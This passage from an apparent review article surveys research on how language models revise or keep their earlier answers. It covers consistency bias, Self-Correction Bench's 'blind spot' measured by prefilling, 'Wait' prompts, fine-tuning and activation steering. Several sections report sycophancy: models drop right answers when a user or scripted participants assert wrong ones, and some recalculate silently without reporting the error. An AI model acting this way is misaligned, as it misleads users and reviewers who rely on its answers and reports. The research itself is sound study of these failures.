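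These tendencies carried over to arithmetic problems. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's responses on factual questions with four options, using Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether its first answer was visible as inputs. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's choices and confidence on the arithmetic problems well.

### Why the model kept its answer

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments, each testing a different explanation for the bias.

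The model might have copied its earlier answer without looking at the question again. To test this, they asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task Gemma always got right, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own right answer. It must therefore have been reading the question on this easy task, although copying could still play some part on harder ones.

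Another possibility is that a model relies more on text in the conversation than on knowledge stored in its weights. The researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the conversation too. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The paper's main text reports no significant difference in size between this bias and the original one, but a figure caption describes this bias as significantly smaller.

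In the last experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to "another LLM (LLM 1) of similar size", and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the model's drive to stay consistent with its own choices.

An ideal reasoner would, if anything, do the opposite, because its own earlier answer gives it no information it could not work out again, while the same answer from a separate model is a second opinion. But besides changing the author's name, the new prompt stated that LLM 1's accuracy was unknown, right before giving the adviser's accuracy as a percentage. This alone could have led the model to discount LLM 1's answer. The result is also in some tension with *Self-Attribution Bias*, in which stating who produced an action made little difference to how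 models rated it.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) found that seeing an earlier correct solution protected a model from a misleading note, whether the solution was presented as the model's own or as another participant's. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. Each trial started from a correct answer by the model, then added a note stating that another participant had chosen a particular wrong option. With no earlier answer in view, 27.6% of the final answers were wrong. This fell to 1.9% when the model's reasoning and answer appeared in its own earlier turn, and to 1.0% when the same text was presented as another participant's solution. One possible reason the result differs from Gemma's is that Gemma had seen only a single letter, whereas Qwen saw a worked argument, which can persuade regardless of who wrote it. Ni also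 tried showing only the answer. After the same note, 8.4% of the final answers were wrong when the answer appeared in the model's own turn and 10.5% when it was attributed to another participant. But about a fifth of the replies in the second arrangement hit the length limit before finishing, so Ni draws no conclusion from it, and the reason for the difference between the two studies remains open.

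### Other models and later work

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment on four other models. The original questions were too easy for GPT-4o and o1-preview, so the options for those two models were closer together.

| Model | First answers right (%) | Fewer changes when the answer was visible (points) | Changed after opposing advice, hidden and shown (%) | Response to opposing advice (ideal = 1) |
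|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.6 | 19.4 | 85.0, 39.2 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.0 | 16.7 | 73.8, 39.2 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 77.9 | 15.3 | 87.9, 83.8 | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 78.2 | 24.5 | 81.8, 36.2 | not measured |

The bias appeared in all four of these models, but seeing its first answer barely reduced how often GPT-4o changed it after opposing advice. The effect on GPT-4o came mainly with neutral advice, where seeing the answer cut changes from 35.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI does not release the scores, and they gave it only 150 questions per condition. The fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often after agreeing advice than after opposing advice, so they did not analyse it further.

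A journal version, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, list its six models: the four in the table plus the much larger DeepSeek 671B and Llama 70B.

Huang and Zhang also found that recent commercial models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, keep an answer that is already in the conversation. They put 240 short moral questions to ten models and calculated how often each would change its verdict if it answered afresh. With their earlier verdicts in view, the models changed them far less often than that, and they changed longer answers less often than shorter ones. When the researchers planted a verdict that a model seldom gave, the models changed it at 53% of the calculated rate if it came without reasons and at about 40% if it came with them.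 This supports the choice-supportive bias, although the researchers calculated the comparison rate and did not hide any answers.

A more direct test of hiding the first answer gave mixed results. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), a model first completed a factual statement correctly, and then three scripted participants gave the same wrong answer. The researchers either left the model's first answer in view or replaced it with "(answer submitted)".

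| Model | Adopted the wrong answer, own answer visible (%) | Own answer hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 71 |

Three of the models kept their first answer more often when they could see it, while Llama kept its answer less often. Llama's prompt had a different layout, which may have contributed. Every first answer in this experiment was right, so changing one could only make it worse.

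### Whether hiding the answer improves accuracy

Kumaran and colleagues report how often the first answers were right but not how often the final ones were. According to Huang and Zhang, the journal version doesn't check changes against the correct answers either. Changing answers less often is good when the first answer was right and bad when it was wrong, so Kumaran and colleagues' results cannot show that hiding the first answer leads to a better final one.

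In one condition, hiding the first answer did not help. About 76% of Gemma's first answers were right, and it changed 85% of its answers when they were hidden and the advice opposed them. With only two options, every change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Even if Gemma corrected every wrong answer, it must also have changed about 61 right answers to wrong ones in every 100 trials, so at most 39% of its final answers were right. The design made this likely, since the advice contradicted the first answer whether or not that answer was right. For trials in which Gemma could see its first answer, the same reasoning only puts final accuracy between 36% and 85%.

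Whether changing an answer corrects it also depends on the model. Huang and Zhang gave models arithmetic problems and then had a user assert the opposite answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, mostly after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, usually without showing any working.

Ni found that when Qwen's first answer was wrong and a note gave the right one, the model accepted the correction 80.2% of the time if it could not see its first answer, and 23.3% of the time if it could see that answer and its reasoning. Seeing its reasoning made the model more likely to keep its first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the note also explained why the right answer was right, the model corrected 71.4% of its wrong answers even with its reasoning in view.

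Which arrangement is better therefore depends on how often the first answer is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and each then meets a short note that contradicts it, correctly if the answer was wrong and incorrectly if it was right. Ni's rates would give these results:

| First answers right | Final answers right, nothing in view | Final answers right, own reasoning in view |
|---|---|---|
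| 80 | 74 | 83 |
| 60 | 76 | 68 |

The two arrangements do equally well when about 69 of the 100 first answers are right. This figure is only an illustration, because real reviewers' comments don't always contradict the first answer and vary in accuracy.

Hiding an answer also differs from fresh-context review, where the reviewer sees the work but not as its own earlier turn. Ni's trials with a quoted solution are closer to fresh-context review. When Ni attributed the wrong reasoning to another participant, a short correct note fixed 44.8% of the answers, compared with 23.3% when the reasoning was in the model's own turn. The model kept right answers about equally often either way. Part of the gap appeared even without a note, and the statistical ranges for the two arrangements overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence that moving the work out of the model's own turn makes its errors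 easier to correct.

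## The self-correction blind spot: how it was measured

*Self-Correction Bench* tests whether models correct errors more readily outside their own turn, on a much larger scale than Ni's trials. It contains 2,047 faulty answers, each shown once in a user's message and once in the model's own reply. Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, posted the first version in July 2025 and has since revised it. The version listed for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 already included the main result, an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 models.

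### One error in two places

The simplest item pairs the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the wrong answer "The answer is 3." In the external condition, the user's message contains both sentences, and the model writes a reply. In Tsui's example, the reply corrects the answer to 2 and explains how addition works.

In the internal condition, the user's message contains only the question. The experimenter writes "The answer is 3." at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue as though it had just produced those words. In the example, the model ends its turn there, leaving the wrong answer uncorrected.

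Programmers call this prefilling. Most closed models don't allow it, so Tsui worked mainly with open models, where the experimenter controls the whole input.

Comparing the two conditions shows whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. A model that leaves "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected in its own reply might be unable to add, or it might be able to add but not recheck its work. If it corrects the same sentence in a user's message, the failure in its own reply was not due to an inability to add.

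A reply counts as a success if it reaches the right final answer, whether or not it mentions the mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and Tsui reviewed 100 per dataset by hand. Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all gave the same verdict on 95% of a sample of 238 replies.

### The formula

Let $A_{\text{user}}$ be the share of items a model gets right when the error is in the user's message, and $A_{\text{own}}$ the share when the same error is in its own reply. Then

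$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

A blind spot of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, and 0 means it recovers equally often whether the error is in its own reply or in the user's message. If a model corrects no errors in the user's message either, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0, because the model shows no ability to correct errors that it could lose.

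Claude Sonnet 4, for example, answered 97.4% of 1,313 arithmetic problems correctly when the faulty solution appeared in the user's message, and 65.5% when it appeared in the model's own reply. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of the second accuracy to the first, or about 0.33.

### The questions and the models

The easiest of the three datasets is SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5". Its 286 items can be answered without intermediate steps. They ask for one more or one less than a number, the letter before or after a given letter, or the larger or smaller of two numbers. The wrong answers are either off by one or the wrong number of the pair.

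GSM8K-SC has 1,313 items based on the school arithmetic problems that Huang and colleagues also used. GPT-4.1 rewrote each step-by-step solution to put a mistake in one chosen step and make the final answer wrong. The mistakes include misreadings of the problem, bad plans and calculation errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash then followed the faulty reasoning to confirm that it led to a wrong answer.

The 448 items of PRM800K-SC are harder and more realistic, because a language model made the errors while trying to solve the problems. One problem asks how many ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table if the members of each party sit together. The faulty solution counts 60 possible orders for each party of five and gets 7,200. Five people can sit in 120 orders, so the answer should be 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800. These errors are still off-policy, because the models Tsui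 tested did not make them.

Seven of the 14 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and four to Meta's Llama family. The others are DeepSeek-V3, Microsoft's phi-4 and Mistral Small. None of the 14 wrote a long reasoning trace before answering. Four of the Qwen models can, but Tsui turned off this ability. Reasoning models showed a much smaller blind spot.

Tsui made each model choose its most likely next word every time and capped replies at 1,024 tokens. Allowing some randomness changed the results little. Raising the cap to 4,096 tokens on the hardest dataset also changed little on average, except for DeepSeek-V3. Its score rose from 77.5% to 93.8% on errors in the user's message but only from 47.5% to 50.9% on errors in its own reply. The shorter cap had therefore hidden part of its blind spot, which grew from 0.39 to 0.46.

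### Results

The table gives averages over the 14 models, with the lowest and highest individual results for errors in the model's own reply.

| Dataset | Right, error in user's message (%) | Right, error in own reply (%) | Lowest and highest model, own reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 0.4 and 97.6 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 1.1 and 58.0 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 1.6 and 47.5 |

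The models did worse on errors in their own replies in every dataset, including SCLI5, where the errors are simple enough for a small child to see. Results varied widely between models. On SCLI5, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, so it had almost no blind spot there, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each recovered from one error in 286. The average blind spot of 64.5% therefore depends heavily on which models were tested, and half of them came from one developer.

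Two closed models allowed prefilling, and both showed the effect.

| Model and dataset | Right, error in user's message (%) | Right, error in own reply (%) | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, SCLI5 | 82.2 | 69.2 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, GSM8K-SC | 88.4 | 32.8 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, PRM800K-SC | 38.2 | 8.0 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SCLI5 | 99.7 | 42.7 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GSM8K-SC | 97.4 | 65.5 | 0.33 |
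| Claude Sonnet 4, PRM800K-SC | 87.7 | 57.6 | 0.34 |

The blind spot averages 52.5% for Haiku and 41.4% for Sonnet. Sonnet 4, the stronger model, had its largest blind spot on the easiest questions, SCLI5, possibly because "The answer is 3." is already a complete reply. The model is then most likely to stop, whereas a long solution leaves more to continue. If so, the SCLI5 result reflects the model's tendency to end its turn more than its ability to judge an error.

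Tsui also tested two kinds of task outside mathematics, using faulty reasoning collected by Tyen and colleagues. In one, the model tracks objects as people swap them, and in the other it works out an order from a list of clues. Across four open models, the average blind spot was 62.8%, close to the figure for mathematics. It was larger for tracking objects (64% to 90%) than for working out an order (33% to 69%). Qwen3-14B, for example, got 99.6% of the tracking problems right when the faulty reasoning was in the user's message and 9.6% when it was in its own reply.

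### Equal ratios and unequal gaps

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when both accuracies are low. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a blind spot of 0.79 on PRM800K-SC, the highest in the table above, but it corrected only 38.2% of those errors even when they appeared in a user's message. The gap between its two accuracies is 30 points. Sonnet 4 has a smaller blind spot on SCLI5, 0.57, but a larger gap of 57 points.

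The open models' results on PRM800K-SC show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Right, error in user's message (%) | Right, error in own reply (%) | Gap (points) | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 8.3 | 67.1 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 11.3 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0 | 45.5 | 25.5 | 0.36 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B have the same blind spot, but moving the error from the model's reply to the user's message leads to four times as many additional correct answers for Qwen. Llama 4 Maverick has a slightly larger blind spot than Llama 3.3 70B, although it recovers from nearly twice as many errors in its own reply. The blind spot is a ratio, which is a reasonable choice for Tsui's question of how much of an existing ability goes unused. Someone deciding whether to move a review into a new conversation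 would learn more from the difference in percentage points.

The ratio also compares totals rather than tracking individual errors. Suppose a model corrects 40 of 100 errors when they appear in the user's message and 20 when the same errors appear in its own reply, for a blind spot of 0.5. If all 20 are among the 40, the model misses half of the errors it corrected in the user's message. If only 12 are, it misses 28 of the 40, or 70%, and corrects 8 that it missed in the user's message.

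Like Li's detection test, the benchmark contains only errors, so it cannot measure false alarms. A model that solved each problem again and ignored the user's text would do very well in the external condition.

### Role, turn position and the request to check

Moving the error from the assistant's turn to the user's also changes what the model has to do next. After a user's message, the model must write a reply, and the obvious reply is an answer to the question. In the internal condition, it is already partway through a reply and can finish by stopping. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary role and position in the conversation separately, and so attributes the effect to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship. A model could show the full blind spot without favouring work it regards as its own.

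The internal condition also differs from in-context self-review because nobody asks the model to check its work. The 64.5% figure measures how rarely models correct themselves unprompted in the middle of a reply, so it does not estimate how much worse a review in the same conversation would be.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's step-by-step solution. They kept the problems on which the model carried on without pointing out the mistake. In every condition, they then asked the model to audit the reasoning so far and name any intermediate result that looked wrong. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other conditions, an extra message repeated it word for word, presented as a user's message, a calculator's output, or a note in the system's memory.

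Repeating the claim made models much more likely to identify and reject the error. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one outside label brought a statistically significant increase, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the wrong claim in its own arithmetic, but flagged it in 86.7% of cases when the claim also appeared as a memory note. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3% when the claim was repeated as a user's message. In the two combinations without a significant increase, the models already flagged at least two-thirds of the errors in the baseline.

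Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran controls to separate that effect from the effect of giving the claim a new role. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the flagging rate by only 6.7 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, setting the copy apart with brackets or a neutral tag, without giving it a new role, raised the rate from 16.7% to between 33% and 40%, while the memory label raised it to 70%. Up to nearly half of the improvement therefore came from marking the claim as a separate object, and the rest came from the role. Each combination had only 30 problems, chosen because the model had already missed the error in them, so the sizes of these effects would not carry over to ordinary work.

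The final answers changed much less. The models often worked out the right result again without mentioning the wrong claim, and the share of right answers rose or fell by no more than about 17 points, which is within chance for samples of 30. This affects how to interpret the blind spot, because Tsui's score counts right answers, whether or not the model points out the error. When the conversation included a request to check, the role mainly affected what the models reported. But a reviewer's job is to report errors, and a model that silently recalculates does not tell the reader that the original was wrong.

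In another of the group's experiments, final answers did depend on the role. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, a wrong claim planted in its own reasoning reached the final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim had an outside label.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which models use software tools, found a similar pattern in a less controlled comparison. Its 968 dialogues contain errors by users and errors by assistants. The 12 models tested reliably identified the users' errors but struggled with the assistants'. They also did much worse at finding and repairing their own earlier mistakes than at diagnosing mistakes in somebody else's dialogue. However, users' errors differ from assistants' errors in using tools, so some may simply be harder to spot, and repairing an error requires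 more than diagnosing one.

### Planted errors and the models' own

Almost no current model would write that 1 + 1 is 3. A model may catch planted errors like this more easily than its own, because they are unlike what it would write. They may also be harder to recover from when they appear in the model's own reply, because training offers few examples of how to continue after such a sentence. Kumar and colleagues' experiments on repairing programs give another reason not to assume that results on planted errors apply to a model's own errors.

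Tsui planted errors because a model's own mistakes don't show why it fails to correct them. It may not know how to solve the problem, or it may know how and still not fix the mistake. Planted errors can include ones that the model certainly knows how to fix. Tsui accepts that the 64.5% therefore describes this controlled test and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

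To study natural errors, Tsui took wrong answers by three small models from two existing collections, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, and put each one in a user message to the model that had written it.

| Source of the errors | Model | Number of errors | Corrected when shown in a user's message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, mathematics | Qwen2 7B | 198 | 6.1 |
| ProcessBench, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 172 | 6.4 |
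| ProcessBench, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 274 | 9.9 |
| RewardBench 2, factual questions | Qwen2.5 7B | 76 | 5.3 |
| RewardBench 2, factual questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 130 | 10.8 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 138 | 4.3 |

The blind-spot formula is uninformative for these collections because they contain only errors that the model had left uncorrected. The model's accuracy on errors in its own reply is therefore zero by construction, and the blind spot would be 1 for any model that corrected at least one error in the user's message. Tsui instead reports the share of errors corrected, which runs from 4.3% to 10.8%. Leaving out the two hardest groups of problems in ProcessBench raises the rates there to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

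These models corrected planted errors in a user's message far more often than their own mistakes. Qwen2.5 7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of GSM8K-SC and 57.6% of PRM800K-SC, and corrected 6.4% of its own mistakes in mathematics. The questions differ, but selection explains much of the contrast, because a model's own mistakes come from problems it finds hard, while a planted error can be in a problem it would have solved easily.

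Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that models could have caught but didn't. When a model corrects its own mistake after seeing it in a user's message, it had the means to correct it all along. When it doesn't, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and still fail to use it, for example because it accepts what the user wrote. The test cannot tell these apart, so the true share may be higher.

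Even the lower bound is uncertain. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten will sometimes get it right on a second attempt by luck, without noticing anything wrong with the first. Asking the model the question again without the wrong answer would show how many of the corrections are due to luck. Some of the rates are also based on very few cases. The 5.3% for Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions is 4 answers out of 76, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

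These results are discouraging for fresh-context review by small models. Across the six rows of the table, the models corrected about 74 of 988 errors, or 7.5%. If a small model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, passing every answer to a new instance would fix about 30 of the 400 wrong ones at that rate. Review would then do more harm than good if it also made more than 5% of the right answers wrong. The models that Samanta and colleagues tested did this to about 10% of right answers.

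Tsui's prompts do not ask for a review, and models might find more faults if explicitly asked to look for them. The natural errors also come only from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A larger model knows more, which should help it recognise a mistake from outside, but the mistakes it still makes are harder ones.

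## The self-correction blind spot: causes and remedies

Tsui argues in *Self-Correction Bench* that models seldom correct their own replies because the examples used to teach them how to reply contain almost no corrections.

### Corrections in the training data

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example replies. People write or select many of these examples, and they prefer polished answers to ones that contain a mistake and its correction.

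Tsui counted seven expressions that can signal a change of mind ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") in eight public datasets. In five ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, which consist of text written by reasoning models, had medians of 30 and 170. On the arithmetic dataset, the tested models used 179.5% more of these expressions when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own reply.

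The counts are only suggestive, because they are totals per example and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies. "But" and "However" also often have nothing to do with correction. The datasets are stand-ins, since companies such as Meta and Alibaba do not publish the fine-tuning data for the models Tsui tested.

A model that writes "wait" is not always correcting itself. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses of the word before the right answer becomes likely, when the model is reconsidering its approach, and uses afterwards, when it is only rechecking its solution.

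### Adding "Wait" after the error

If models can correct themselves but lack the habit, supplying the first word of a correction might be enough to prompt one. Tsui appended "Wait" to the error in the model's own reply and let the model continue. Several reasoning models start with "Wait" on their own. QwQ-32B did so in 76.8% of its continuations on the hardest dataset.

| Condition (average of 14 models, % right) | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
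|---|---|---|---|
| Error in user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in own reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Error in own reply, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in own reply, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Error in own reply, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

Adding "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. The weights had not changed, so the models must already have been able to fix most of these errors. Calculated from the averages in the table, the blind spot after "Wait" is still about 19% on PRM800K-SC and slightly negative on SCLI5, where the models did better than when the error was in the user's message.

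That negative figure points to a flaw in the comparison. Tsui added "Wait" only when the error was in the model's own reply, but the word may also help when the error is in a user's message. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) made models start their replies with "Wait a minute" after a user had stated something false. This can make models challenge the statement more often, and for some models in English the rate matched that of a direct request to verify it. If "Wait" helps in both cases, adding it to both conditions would leave a blind spot larger than 7%.

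Any added word also prevents the model from stopping, which matters most for the one-line answers in SCLI5. Comparing "Wait" with a neutral word would show how much of the gain comes from having to continue. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) makes this comparison, but for correct steps, in a version of the open model OLMo-3 trained by reinforcement learning. Models acting as judges classed the text after "Wait," as a revision 15.3 points more often than the text after "Next,", but the value changed no more often (a difference of −1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points). This result is mildly reassuring about false alarms, in which the model changes a correct value and which Tsui's benchmark cannot measure.

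Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the conversational role rather than the word "Wait." When they repeated a wrong claim as a user's message, putting "Wait," in front of it did no better than the bare claim in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because Chen's "Wait" was part of the user's message, while Tsui's began the model's own next sentence.

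General warnings did worse than a plain request to audit. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to audit its reasoning, it flagged the wrong claim in 5 of 30 problems. When they warned it that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it flagged the wrong claim in 1, and when they warned it that the intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, it flagged none.

### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

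To test the training-data explanation directly, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts in two passes. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The average blind spot on the benchmark fell by 76.0%, even though the benchmark is mostly mathematical and more than 98% of the training examples came from other subjects.

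Because the blind spot is a ratio, it also shrinks when a model gets worse at correcting errors in a user's message. That happened on two of the three datasets:

| Dataset | Right, error in user's message, before → after (%) | Right, error in own reply, before → after (%) | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7 → 67.8 | 13.6 → 61.9 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2 → 55.6 | 1.9 → 36.3 | 0.97 → 0.35 |
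| PRM800K-SC | 18.1 → 29.5 | 2.0 → 23.2 | 0.89 → 0.21 |

Most of the improvement is real, since accuracy on errors in the model's own reply rose by 21 to 48 points. If accuracy on errors in the user's message had stayed at its original level, the blind spot would still have fallen well below where it started, to 0.22 on SCLI5 and 0.44 on GSM8K-SC. But the loss of 10 to 12 points in that accuracy on those datasets matters for review, because a fresh-context reviewer reads the work in a user's message, where the fine-tuned model had become less reliable on the easier questions.

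DeepSeek's training on about 600,000 reasoning traces had a similar effect on a larger scale. Two Llama models that DeepSeek trained this way had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than the Llama models Tsui compared them with.

These results show that examples containing corrections are enough to shrink the blind spot, but not that a lack of such examples created it. Reasoning traces also teach a model to work at greater length, which could itself help the model recover from errors. Tsui ran a control on the same data and attributes a large share of the reduction to the error-correcting content. However, Tsui notes that the solutions left in the control still contain something like trial and correction, because they work through multiple-choice options and rule out the wrong ones.

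### Steering the model's internal state

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. In activation steering, researchers find how activations differ between two situations, then add or subtract that difference while the model runs. If the model's behaviour shifts as predicted, the difference helps cause that behaviour.

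Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's own reply and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences over $N$ errors:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h^{(i)}_{\text{own}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\right)$$

Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. When the model processed an error in its own reply, Tsui changed the activation from $h$ to $h + \alpha d$ at the error token only. A negative $\alpha$ moves the model towards the state it would be in if the user had written the error. Tsui chose layer 13 after trying different settings.

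One control steered in the opposite direction, and the other in a random direction of the same size. The table shows the share of correct answers at $\alpha = -3$.

| Model and dataset | No steering (%) | Steered (%) | Opposite direction (%) | Random direction (%) | Error in user's message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 65.2 |
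| Llama 3.1 8B, PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 57.6 |

Steering beat the random control in five of the six rows. The exception was Qwen on SCLI5, which had little blind spot to remove. Tsui calculated the direction from GSM8K-SC alone, so its success on PRM800K-SC and with Llama on SCLI5 suggests it represents something more general than a kind of arithmetic mistake.

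Steering closed 38% to 71% of the gap between the two conditions for Llama, but only 15% to 18% for Qwen on the two datasets where it worked. Stronger steering ($\alpha = -5$) raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K-SC to 60.8% but lowered Llama's on SCLI5 to 27.3%. At that strength, steering in the opposite direction also helped Qwen. With $\alpha = -5$, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn and then corrected the error, as if it were replying to a user's message.

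Tsui found that adding "Wait" barely shifts the activations along $d$ at layer 13, by the equivalent of an $\alpha$ of −0.09 for Llama and −0.01 for Qwen. But on PRM800K-SC, "Wait" raised Llama from 2.0% to 19.4% and Qwen from 14.1% to 44.2%, more than steering at $\alpha = -3$ did, so it seems to work by a nearly separate mechanism. Tsui suspects that models learn in pretraining that "wait" usually precedes reconsideration.

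This result comes from two small models, and the shift measurement was taken at one layer. If the result holds more widely, moving work into a user's message and prompting a model to reconsider would be different remedies, and combining them could help more than either alone.

### Reasoning models

Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some had a slightly negative one. Adding "Wait" brought ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts. The table shows accuracy on errors in the model's own reply, averaged over the three datasets.

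| Ordinary model and reasoning counterpart | Ordinary model (%) | Ordinary model with "Wait" (%) | Reasoning counterpart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 and phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off and on | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

The Qwen3 rows complicate the explanation from training data. Each row compares the same weights with reasoning on and off. Those weights had already learned to reason and correct, but they still had the blind spot when reasoning was off. Training may teach a model to correct itself, but the format of the conversation affects whether it does.

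The clearest exception is on the easiest questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 90.6% of SCLI5 right when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% when it was in its own reply, a blind spot of 0.49. On the hardest dataset its two scores were almost equal, at 49.1% and 48.9%, but it failed on about half of the errors in both cases.

Results from other studies are mixed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the planted claim in all 57 trials, whether or not the claim reappeared under another role. Qwen3-30B with reasoning on flagged it in 53.3% of trials, and relabelling the claim as a memory note raised that rate by 30 percentage points. *Self-Attribution Bias* reports that more reasoning also failed to remove models' bias in rating their own actions.

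Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest counter-evidence in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They inserted a complete line of faulty reasoning, written by a much smaller model, into the reasoning traces of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models and let them continue. Accuracy on mathematics, science and programming questions dropped sharply, and telling the models in advance to spot and correct their mistakes changed almost nothing. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the reasoning was wrong or solved a slightly different question, but only to about half of what the models scored from scratch.

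Yang and colleagues also showed the models the same passages outside their own reasoning traces and asked whether each one was helpful. Large models almost always recognised reasoning about an irrelevant question, yet failed to recover from it when it appeared in their own trace, which looks like a blind spot. Even outside the trace, they were poor at recognising reasoning that addressed the right question but got it wrong, and they did much worse at this than at solving the question themselves. Moving the text out of the trace would not have been enough for errors of this kind.

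These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Because most closed models don't allow prefilling, researchers cannot easily repeat Tsui's test on the strongest models of 2026. *SIRIS* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It tested whether models can tell when an error in a simulation invalidates a research recommendation, and had them review their first verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. GPT-6 Astra gained mainly by restoring valid recommendations that it had wrongly abandoned at first. Recent models can therefore correct their own work, but new errors can still cancel most of the benefit. The test did not vary who appeared to have written the first verdict, so it does not show whether the blind spot persists in these models.

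### Errors planted partway through a solution

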